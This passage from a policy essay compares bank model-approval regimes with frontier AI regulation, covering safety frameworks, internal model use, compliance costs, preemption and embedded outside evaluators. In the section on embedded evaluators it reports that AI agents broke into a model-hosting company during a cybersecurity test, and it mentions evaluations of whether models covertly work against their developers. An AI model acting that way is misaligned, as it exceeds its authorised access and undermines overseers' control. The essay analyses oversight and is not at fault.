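| Who must agree before use? | The national supervisor | Nobody | Nobody |
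| What evidence must the firm provide? | Years of default records and a trial period | A framework and summaries of risk assessments | A framework and a detailed report on each model it puts on the market |
| Who checks the evidence? | The supervisor and the bank's own control unit and auditors | Mainly the developer, plus an outside auditor in Illinois from 2028 | The developer, often with outside evaluators, and the Commission if it chooses |
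| Can the regulator withdraw permission? | Yes | There is no permission to withdraw | There is no permission, but the Commission can require withdrawal of a model |
| What minimum applies whatever the firm concludes? | Minimum estimates, and in many countries an output floor and a leverage ratio | No minimum safeguards | No fixed minimum safeguards |

The most important difference is who bears the burden of proof. A bank must use the standardised approach until it satisfies its supervisor that its model meets the conditions. An AI developer can release its model unless someone shows that the developer has broken the law. Even the Commission, which has the strongest powers in the table, must find a breach or a serious concern before it can act.

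A bank also has a tested alternative if its supervisor rejects its model. It can calculate its capital requirement with the regulator's risk weights and continue lending. AI has no agreed standardised approach, so a regulator that rejected a developer's assessment would have to block the AI model or devise its own conditions. This makes rejection a more drastic step for an AI regulator than for a bank supervisor.

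### One change under both systems

In the EU, a bank needs its supervisor's permission before making a material change to an approved model. Under a 2014 EU regulation, a change is material if, among other tests, it would lower the risk-weighted assets covered by the rating system by at least 15%. Suppose a bank wants to replace its model for corporate loans with one that halves the PD on a portfolio like the one in the earlier example, from 1% to 0.5%. The portfolio's risk-weighted assets would fall by about 25%, so the bank would have to keep using the old estimates until the supervisor agreed.

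Anthropic faced no such step when it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

No law required anyone's consent to this change:

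- **California.** SB 53 was in force. A developer that materially changes the framework it publishes under the law has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The state does not have to accept the justification.
- **New York and Illinois.** New York's law had not taken effect, and Illinois had not yet passed its own. The Illinois law also asks only for publication and a justification within 30 days.
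- **The EU.** Anthropic had signed the code of practice, under which developers send the Commission their updated frameworks. The code does not require the Commission's approval, and the Commission's enforcement powers were still six months away.

Even California's requirement to give a justification may not have applied, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore keep its more ambitious promises in a document that the state cannot enforce.

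Under the new policy, Anthropic was still bound by the EU code to hold back a model whose risks the company judged unacceptable. But Anthropic also sets the criteria for that judgement.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful developer pauses alone, less careful rivals may take the lead, and the public may be no safer. A supervisor should not accept a similar argument from a bank whose competitors have lower default estimates, because the number of borrowers who default does not depend on what other banks estimate. In AI, the risk to the public does depend partly on what rivals do. A regulator might have accepted the developer's argument, but under the existing laws, only Anthropic had to decide whether it was right.

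The comparison with a bank's model is also imperfect because a pledge to pause is closer to a bank's policy on how much risk to take than to an estimate of default. Supervisors review such policies under Pillar 2 but do not usually have to approve every change. A bank that decides to take more risk must still meet its minimum capital requirement, whereas no legal minimum replaced Anthropic's pledge when the company dropped it.

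### Models used inside the company

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Kwon and Casper examined how the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and a proposed federal bill treated internal use at the start of 2026. They explain that internal models can be riskier than public ones. Developers often remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because staff find the unrestricted version more useful. Developers may also let the model change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

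Kwon and Casper found gaps in the rules on which models are covered, when developers must reassess them and what regulators can see. In California and New York, a developer must review its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to how many people use the model, for how long, or how much the company relies on its results. A model can also go from experiment to everyday tool with no clear point when the duty begins.

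The EU's coverage is wider but depends on several untested interpretations of its AI Act. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use". Its preamble treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once the developer has built it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that this would cover most internal models in regular use. They think the exemption for scientific research should not apply when a developer uses AI to speed up its commercial work.

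A model can also change gradually after its assessment. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure. In California and New York, developers write their own criteria for what counts as a substantial change, and the EU's code also relies on their judgement. Bank rules are stricter about model changes, but German banks could still underestimate the risk of new loans without changing the approved model.

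Regulators may not know that an AI model exists if its developer uses it only internally. Such a model also doesn't attract the users, researchers and journalists who can report problems with a public one. Developers must send California and New York regular summaries of their assessments of internal risks. Kwon and Casper object that the summaries omit the underlying test data and that neither state has a way to verify them. Developers can also report to California less often than the quarterly schedule Kwon and Casper describe, because the law lets them choose "another reasonable schedule" if they inform the state.

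In the EU, a developer has to submit its most detailed reports only when it puts a model on the market. The Commission can ask for more, but it has to know what to ask for.

The Illinois audit requirement, which became law after their analysis, could fill part of this gap. If a developer promised in its framework to assess the models it uses internally but didn't, an auditor with enough access could find out. The audit would be less useful if the framework were vague about internal use.

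Kwon and Casper describe several remedies but don't recommend one. A law could apply once a model does important work for the company or has access to sensitive systems. This would target the risk well, but regulators would have to rely on the developer to report when that happens. A limit on the total computing used to run a model would be easier to verify, although it might catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Developers could also keep records of every significant change for inspectors to examine.

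Banking offers a precedent for regulating internal tools. No customer uses a bank's credit model, but the supervisor still examines it before the bank can rely on it. The supervisor learns that the model exists because the bank has to ask for permission, whereas an AI developer has no such reason to disclose a model it uses only internally.

### Would approval work better?

Approval did not stop German banks from underestimating defaults. It might work even less well for AI, because a bank supervisor can compare estimates with actual defaults. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model will contribute to a catastrophe at 0.1% a year. If that estimate is right, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99%. If the true risk is 2% a year, the chance is still 82%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore barely help a regulator tell which figure was right.

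A regulator that approves a model can also end up vouching for it. Northern Rock planned a higher dividend after its supervisor approved its models. A supervisor may also be slow to admit that a model it approved is unsafe, because this would expose its own mistake.

Official certification could protect a company as well as the public. The version of the bill described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) would have given developers immunity from civil claims for harm caused by a certified model, so victims could have lost their right to compensation if the certifier had missed a danger. The final law removed the immunity. A court may consider an audit as evidence but need not treat it as conclusive, and the state must declare that it does not endorse any model.

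Publication avoids this problem because a state that only receives a framework has not vouched for it. Publication also lets outsiders react quickly. Journalists reported Anthropic's change of policy the same month, whereas researchers needed confidential central bank data to find out how much German banks had underestimated defaults. But publication did not oblige Anthropic to change course, and some of the most important information stays private. For example, California exempts reports on internal use from its public records law.

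Making published promises enforceable may also encourage developers to promise less. Under SB 53, a company can be penalized for skipping a test it committed to, so writing a vaguer framework lowers its risk of a penalty. The ban on misleading statements does not fully solve this, because it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so a developer could underestimate a risk for years without breaking the rule.

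The best argument for approval is that it gives the regulator bargaining power before the firm acts. The bank in the earlier output-floor example needs 5.8 billion of capital at the full floor, but would need 8 billion without permission to use its models. If equity costs 10 percentage points more than debt, permission saves the bank 220 million a year, so it has a strong reason to fix whatever the supervisor objects to. Once a developer has released an AI model, customers may depend on it and a recall becomes harder. If the developer has also published the weights, a recall may be impossible.

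The state laws have adopted much of the flexibility that Schuett and colleagues recommended but, apart from the Illinois audit, little of the close oversight they wanted alongside it. The EU comes closer to that oversight because the Commission can test a model instead of relying on the developer's summary, require a recall even if the developer considers the risk acceptable, and impose fines large enough to affect the developer's decisions.

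These powers narrow the gap with banking most for models already on sale, where the Commission can see the product and demand the evidence behind it, and least for models that developers use only internally. The Commission also needs enough skilled staff to challenge the developers' tests. Bank supervisors faced the same problem, even though they could refuse to approve a bank's model.

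## Whether AI rules favour the largest developers

Basel II helped the largest banks directly, because a bank that won approval for its models could hold less capital than a smaller competitor with the same loans. Most frontier AI laws instead place their main duties on large developers and exempt small ones. Critics still accuse large developers of wanting regulation because it will hold back their competitors.

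David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for state rules that were damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge in August 2026, after he had left the post. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that the company tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training costs.

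Amodei is right about the exemptions, but the rules could still favour the largest developers. A small firm that succeeds will eventually cross the threshold, and it may then find the rules harder to meet than the companies already covered do.

### Which developers the thresholds catch

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has argued that thresholds based on computing or training costs would catch startups, which may spend heavily on a model before they have many customers. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) adds that training costs are hard to assign. If one developer spends $10 million refining a model that cost another developer $40 million, a regulator could put the cost of the result at $10 million or $50 million. The paper favours a revenue threshold because a company with high revenue can pay for lawyers and auditors.

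State legislators have mostly moved toward thresholds based on a developer's revenue. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 relied on computing and training costs. It could cover even a $5 million model if the developer had distilled it from a frontier model, using the larger model to train the smaller one. The amended law has the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's, according to the National Law Review.

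Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in sparing the AI companies it invests in from regulation, and some of its examples would exempt far more than startups. One is a Texas proposal with a $100 billion revenue threshold, which Appenzeller and Perault thought would still separate small companies from large ones. That threshold would have exempted Anthropic in August 2026, when its revenue was running at a reported $65 billion a year.

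Revenue thresholds also miss a developer that has raised billions from investors but has few customers. Anthropic's June framework would cover such a developer through its research-spending test, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a safety framework only if the developer's revenue also exceeded $50 million. Anthropic's version could therefore burden a well-funded newcomer before it had sold anything, which might suit an established company. But it also closes a gap, because a model's danger does not depend on its sales.

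Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks a fixed computing threshold could come to cover small firms, because today's frontier model will soon be ordinary. In *SB 1047*, a16z made a similar argument, citing cheaper computing and more efficient algorithms. Cheaper computing would bring smaller firms above the threshold, but unless the law also covered models of equivalent ability, more efficient algorithms would have the opposite effect, because a developer could build the same model with fewer operations.

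Few small firms were close to the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimated that training at that level cost about $100 million and counted fewer than ten developers with models above 1.5 × 10^25. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is more likely to cover a startup, because it has no revenue test and training at that level would cost about $10 million at the same price per operation. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds over time, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

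Appenzeller and Perault would rather regulate how people use AI than how companies develop it, but this might not help small firms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules on use can be just as burdensome, because the compliance costs then fall on the businesses that use AI, many of which are small.

### What compliance costs

Nobody seems to have published a sound estimate of what a frontier AI law costs a developer. Rinehart (2025) came closest in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, by asking several language models to read the RAISE bill and estimate the hours of work it would require. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

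These figures are guesses by language models, not measurements from a developer's records. New York has also since changed the law. Rinehart's earlier study, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.*, called compliance-cost estimates "notoriously unreliable". He found that language models predicted much higher costs than official sources for two other sets of rules, and inferred that the official figures were too low. But the models' estimates could equally have been too high.

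Estimates of compliance costs under the EU's AI Act are no better suited to frontier developers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and up to 17% of development costs. Both figures can be true only of a project that costs about €2.4 million, far less than a frontier model costs.

The example below is therefore hypothetical. It compares a developer just above the threshold, with $510 million in revenue, to a market leader with $65 billion. The first two rows price Rinehart's first-year hours at an assumed $200 each. The third uses an invented figure of $10 million, because outside audits, security and model testing could cost far more than staff time.

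| Assumed first-year cost | Share of revenue, smaller developer | Share of revenue, market leader |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million (1,070 hours) | 0.04% | 0.0003% |
| $0.6 million (2,810 hours) | 0.11% | 0.0009% |
| $10 million (invented) | 2.0% | 0.015% |

The smaller developer's share is 127 times the leader's in every row only because the example assumes both pay the same amount. The leader probably has more models to test and more incidents to report. If it spent ten times as much as the smaller developer, the smaller developer's share would be about 13 times the leader's.

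The size of the cost matters more than the ratio. Suppose a developer keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue. To recover a cost of $0.6 million, it would need about $3 million of revenue beyond the threshold, which would hardly affect its plans. A cost of $10 million would require $50 million, so the developer might delay a product to stay below the threshold. Even so, $10 million is a tenth of the 2025 estimate of the cost of a single training run with 10^26 operations.

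Andreessen Horowitz's *AI Model Facts* argues that disclosure is expensive because a company must make sure its statements contain no errors that could lead to a penalty. A large legal team can absorb this work more easily than a small one. The mechanism is credible, but the paper gives no data for the "steep compliance costs" it describes. In *The Evidence Gap*, the firm itself acknowledges that judges almost never have the data to weigh the costs and benefits of state laws well.

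Economies of scale in compliance also do not have to end competition. Kahn notes that restaurant chains probably find safety rules easier to follow than independent restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is imperfect because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. In AI, computing costs are likely to exclude many more competitors than compliance costs.

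### Rules built on existing practice

A law modelled on what leading developers already do requires little new work from them. Rinehart quotes Alex Bores, the legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, as saying it would "not require many changes" from most AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI first published safety frameworks in 2023, so they had already done much of the work. A newer company that reaches $500 million in revenue without a framework must write one, arrange tests and set up a way to report incidents.

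The FRONTIER Act could increase this advantage by requiring frameworks to incorporate widely accepted industry approaches. If those approaches came to be the leaders' methods, a newcomer might have to use them even if it had a cheaper way of managing the same risk. But the laws require developers to publish their frameworks, so a newcomer can copy much of the work. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

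A developer that already tests its models carefully also gains when the law makes its rivals, including large ones such as Meta and xAI, do the same. Bores wanted this result because he thought no company should profit from abandoning its safety plan. A rule that benefits an established company can therefore also make the public safer.

### Open-weight developers

An open-weight developer releases the model itself, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI and whose founders include Meta and IBM, campaigned against the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act. It made three main objections:

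- The bill prohibited the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but an open-weight developer cannot foresee every misuse.
- Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including unauthorised use of released weights, which they had no practical way to monitor.
- A developer would have to assess the risks of every smaller model that others distilled from its own.

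The technical part of this complaint is sound. Ball, who favours some oversight of frontier developers, also notes that open-weight developers often cannot monitor how people use their models, and that users can remove the safeguards with little computing power. But the AI Alliance's claim that the law would deprive New York's startups of useful models was a prediction, made before the governor had signed the bill. The Alliance's founders, which are not small companies, also had an interest in the outcome.

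New York addressed part of the criticism by reducing the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and by bringing the law closer to California's, which does not ban releasing an unreasonably risky model. An open-weight developer can publish a framework and test a model before release as well as any other developer can.

A developer that releases a model's weights openly cannot fully comply with a duty to suspend or recall it, because it cannot retrieve copies that people have downloaded. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power and the European Commission's recall power could therefore discourage open release and help developers that keep their weights private. However, safety is a reason to treat open weights more strictly, since a mistaken release is permanent. A law could address both concerns by requiring tougher tests before an open release instead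 of a recall that the developer cannot carry out.

### Who gains from preemption

Overriding strict state laws on frontier AI would mainly help the developers those laws cover. A startup with $50 million in revenue would gain little if Congress overrode a duty that applies only to companies with at least $500 million.

In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism". Congress would copy recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI would have kept duties it already faced or expected to face, and gained protection from stricter state laws in future.

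Trade groups say preemption helps small firms. At the December 2026 debate that Keith reported, Schruers cited conflicting rules on checking users' ages and different definitions of AI products. Such conflicts could be a serious cost for a small business, but they come mostly from laws on the use of AI, so they do not justify overriding frontier laws that exempt the same business.

The frontier laws also differ less than this argument suggests. A developer that meets New York's deadline for incident reports will usually meet California's too, because New York's is shorter. Utah's failed bill used the same thresholds as California's law, according to Broadband Breakfast. The laws could diverge more in future, because New York's regulators can write further rules, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes.

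Anthropic's draft bill drew the same suspicion as OpenAI's blueprint. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the bill read as if the company's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The spending shows effort but not motive, since a company that sincerely wanted strict rules would lobby too.

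Anthropic's response is some evidence against the harshest reading. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the company would revise the preemption language. He said states should keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but considers it inadequate, because the draft lacked the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had said should come first. Stanciuc (2026) attributes the planned revision to criticism from safety advocates in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic therefore changed its position under public pressure of a kind that small banks never managed to put on the IIF.

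### What would settle the question

The laws' terms place the main duties on large developers, so preempting stricter frontier laws would mainly relieve those developers. Congress has not yet preempted them. Established developers plausibly also gain from familiar rules and fixed costs, but the evidence is too weak to say how much. Any duty to recall a released model clearly disadvantages open-weight developers, much more than a duty to publish does.

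The most useful data would be the compliance spending of developers just above and well above $500 million, excluding tests they would run anyway. Illinois's audits should provide some of this after 2028, if developers disclose the fees. Researchers could also check whether companies keep their revenue or training runs just below a threshold, although with so few developers near it, one or two cases might be coincidence. To test the AI Alliance's prediction, researchers would need records of open-weight models that developers withheld or delayed, and the reasons they gave at the time.

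## Safeguards against industry influence over the rules

Regulators cannot write workable rules for banks or AI developers without talking to them, but those conversations give the companies a chance to shape the rules. Pagliari (2012), in *Making Good Financial Regulation*, sorts the remedies into three groups. Some bring more people into the debate, some change the regulator's staffing, funding or procedures, and some expose its decisions to outside scrutiny.

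### Outsiders, drafts and meetings

Small banks objected to Basel II after regulators had already spent years on the IRB approach, and the academics who warned about crises had no organisation to support them. A regulator could address both problems by inviting outsiders before it chooses an approach and paying those who cannot afford to take part. There is little direct evidence that this works, but Anthropic's promise to revise its draft bill after safety advocates criticised it suggests that organised outsiders can influence a draft if they see it in time.

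Some AI policymaking involves outsiders early. Outside groups helped draft the EU's code of practice, and California must consult safety experts on its criteria for auditors. But none of the state laws or federal bills described earlier sets aside money for outsiders.

The Basel Committee published its drafts but kept its meetings private, so the industry's confidential talks with the committee's chairman in 1995 became public only years later. American agencies generally must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them. Congress has no such duty when it writes a bill, and the public learned of Anthropic's draft only because Politico obtained it.

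### What public comments bring to regulators

Companies could misuse an open procedure by overwhelming a regulator with technical material that only they can interpret. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They collected 13,698 comments, removed the short, duplicate and unreadable ones, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

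| Commenter | Citations, relative to a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 |
| Government body | 2.15 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 |
| Individual | 0.62 |

Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did, so businesses may leave legal arguments to them.

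More than half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of them made 55% of these citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses and 9 universities. About 42% of citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, and this share did not clearly differ between types of commenter.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture a regulator, but they could not measure whether the evidence in comments changed any rule, because many of the proposals had not led to one. They cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They also call civil society groups "honest brokers" who keep a regulator's options open, but a count of citations cannot show this,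 because a group can cite fifty sources for a single conclusion. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, which Tran and colleagues did not study.

### Impact studies, staff and public testing

Regulators were free to ignore the results of Basel II's impact studies. The fifth study forecast that large banks' capital requirements would fall by 6.8%, but the Committee left its scaling factor unchanged. If it had been obliged to recalibrate, the Committee would have had to raise those requirements by about 7% or explain publicly why it had not.

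Although AI has no single quantity like capital to forecast, a regulator could ask several developers to assess the same model under their own safety frameworks, much as American agencies compared banks' estimates for the same loans. If one developer placed the model above its danger threshold and another placed it below its own, the regulator would know that the thresholds differed in practice. No law described earlier requires such a test or obliges a regulator to act on the result.

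The case for limiting movement between industry and regulators is weaker. Some of the officials behind Basel II had worked in banking or later joined a bank, but studies disagree on whether such careers make regulators more lenient. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) recommends a cooling-off period before officials can join AI developers. This could make it harder to hire regulators, because many of the people who can judge a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one. California's new rule bars AI auditors from taking a job with a client during the audit but not afterward.

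A regulator with its own experts depends less on what companies tell it. Approval of banks' models seems to have worked less well where supervisors were overstretched. Governments have part of this safeguard for AI. The European Commission can test an AI model itself, and Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ technical staff. But Mehta notes that CAISI cannot compel developers to report incidents and has concentrated since 2025 on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

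### Who appoints and pays the evaluators

Stronger rules on outside audits seem to have limited the fall in banks' risk weights. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would go further than an ordinary audit by hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI.

The argument for embedding evaluators is that a test just before release comes too late. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models and stands to gain from embedded evaluation, but its argument is sound. Embedded evaluators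 can also see models that a developer never releases, which most current laws cover poorly.

Anthropic first chose Accenture, a large consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess.

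Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might meet that standard because it has many other clients, but might still have a reason not to offend a business partner.

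Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, objecting to the programme's small scale. He said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thinks resembles contract work.

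Apollo will publish two reports, under these terms:

- OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions.
- It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

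Readers may therefore learn that Apollo found a problem but be unable to judge the evidence. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI says they meet its commitments under the White House accord, which called for less than Altman promised.

Evaluators also rely on staff to tell them where to look. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

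In each case the developer chose its evaluators and agreed the terms with them. A developer can also decline to renew an agreement with an evaluator it finds too strict, whereas a bank cannot replace its supervisor. In June, Anthropic suggested that the government assign evaluators and that an industry fund pay them, which would remove the pressure on evaluators to please the developer, but its later draft bill dropped the requirement for separate funding.

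Independence alone would not give an evaluator power over the outcome. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not influence development decisions. The pledges are voluntary, so a developer could read a critical report and continue development anyway.

### Three proposals for a new system

| | Self-regulatory body | Private governance | System-wide supervision |
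|---|---|---|---|
| Main author | Thomas | Ball | Mehta |
| Must developers join? | Yes | No | Not at first |
| Who sets the standards? | An industry body, with government approval | Competing private bodies, under government licence | A government coordinator |
| What can happen to a developer that falls short? | Fines or suspension of a model | Loss of protection from some lawsuits | Tighter controls on its models |

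The self-regulatory proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. Brokers must join it, industry fees pay for it, and the SEC supervises it. In April, Thomas (2026) suggested an equivalent for AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. He argued that a developer could then spend more on safety without falling behind its rivals, because they would face the same rules. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan on 14 July. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Tabassi and Duffy), Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing another version.

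*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes safeguards to keep developers from capturing a rule-writing body they belong to. Independent governors would have a majority of two or three on the board, and a levy on computing providers would fund the body. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the government supervisor could impose its own. Thomas also expects the body to hire engineers at around $1 million a year, a salary Congress does not allow for civil servants.

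Developers could weaken this design by blocking any independent governor they expected to be strict, because each new one would need the support of most of the industry's governors as well as most of the independent ones. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might have a dozen, so a few companies could control the industry's votes. Thomas accepts that a small membership concentrates power, but thinks it would also make the members easier to watch. The Cato Institute outlines a version in which a federal agency makes the final decision on blocking a model.

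Ball would make oversight optional and reward developers for accepting it. The government would license several private bodies to set standards and audit developers once a year. A certified developer could not be sued under tort law for harm caused by a customer's misuse of its model. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Developers might all choose the most lenient certifying body. To discourage this, the government could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end protection from lawsuits for every developer it had certified. Thomas objects that this threat is weak for a specialised body with few members. Revocation might also be too drastic for a large body, since a government could hesitate to expose several leading developers to lawsuits because one had failed. Victims of misuse would bear part of the cost, because they could not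 sue a certified developer that had merely been careless. Ball would consider limiting the protection to smaller disasters, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage.

Mehta draws on Basel III's measures for the financial system as a whole, and so addresses the 2001 warning that regulators were examining banks one at a time. Developers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches in their internal models to a government coordinator, which could notice, for example, that the same attack worked on two companies' models. Controls would tighten across the industry when capabilities were advancing quickly. They would also depend on scores for each model, including one for how much damage it could do:

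effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely used models. A model trained with 10^26 operations, with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.4, would score 2 × 10^25. A second score is the number of hours that experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. An hour with full access counts five times as much as an hour through the public interface.

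The first score has the same weakness as a bank's loss given default. If the developer argued its autonomy estimate down from 0.5 to 0.25, the score would halve even though the model had not changed. The score would also halve if a rival released a model twice as autonomous as any before it, because the scale is relative. Mehta acknowledges that developers would try to manipulate the scores and that the numbers could give false assurance. He also warns that a government could use the reporting system to coerce companies, and proposes limits on the data it collects and an expiry date for its powers.

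### A minimum that the developer does not calculate

Most of these safeguards work only if someone notices that a developer has understated a risk and is willing to act. If an outside evaluator catches 80% of serious understatements and the regulator catches half of the rest, one in ten still gets through. The actual share could be much higher, because an industry that has persuaded the regulator to trust its methods may have persuaded the evaluator too.

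A fixed minimum limits the damage from errors that nobody catches. The output floor does this for banks, even if a supervisor believes every number in a bank's model. Mehta proposes using standard tables for autonomy and reach in the same way. If the tables gave a model a score of 4 × 10^25 and the developer's own estimate was 1 × 10^25, a floor of 72.5% would raise the score to 2.9 × 10^25.

A law could set a simpler minimum that doesn't need a score. For every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, it could require specified protection against theft and an outside test before employees rely on the model. This would burden some harmless models and miss dangerous ones trained with less computing. The state laws contain no such minimum, and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, which could lead to one.

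Companies can lobby over a minimum too, as banks and their allies did when they won delays and exceptions to the output floor. But a published minimum is easy to monitor. Anyone would notice if regulators cut the floor from 72.5% to 60%, whereas a bank's low risk estimates can go unnoticed for years.
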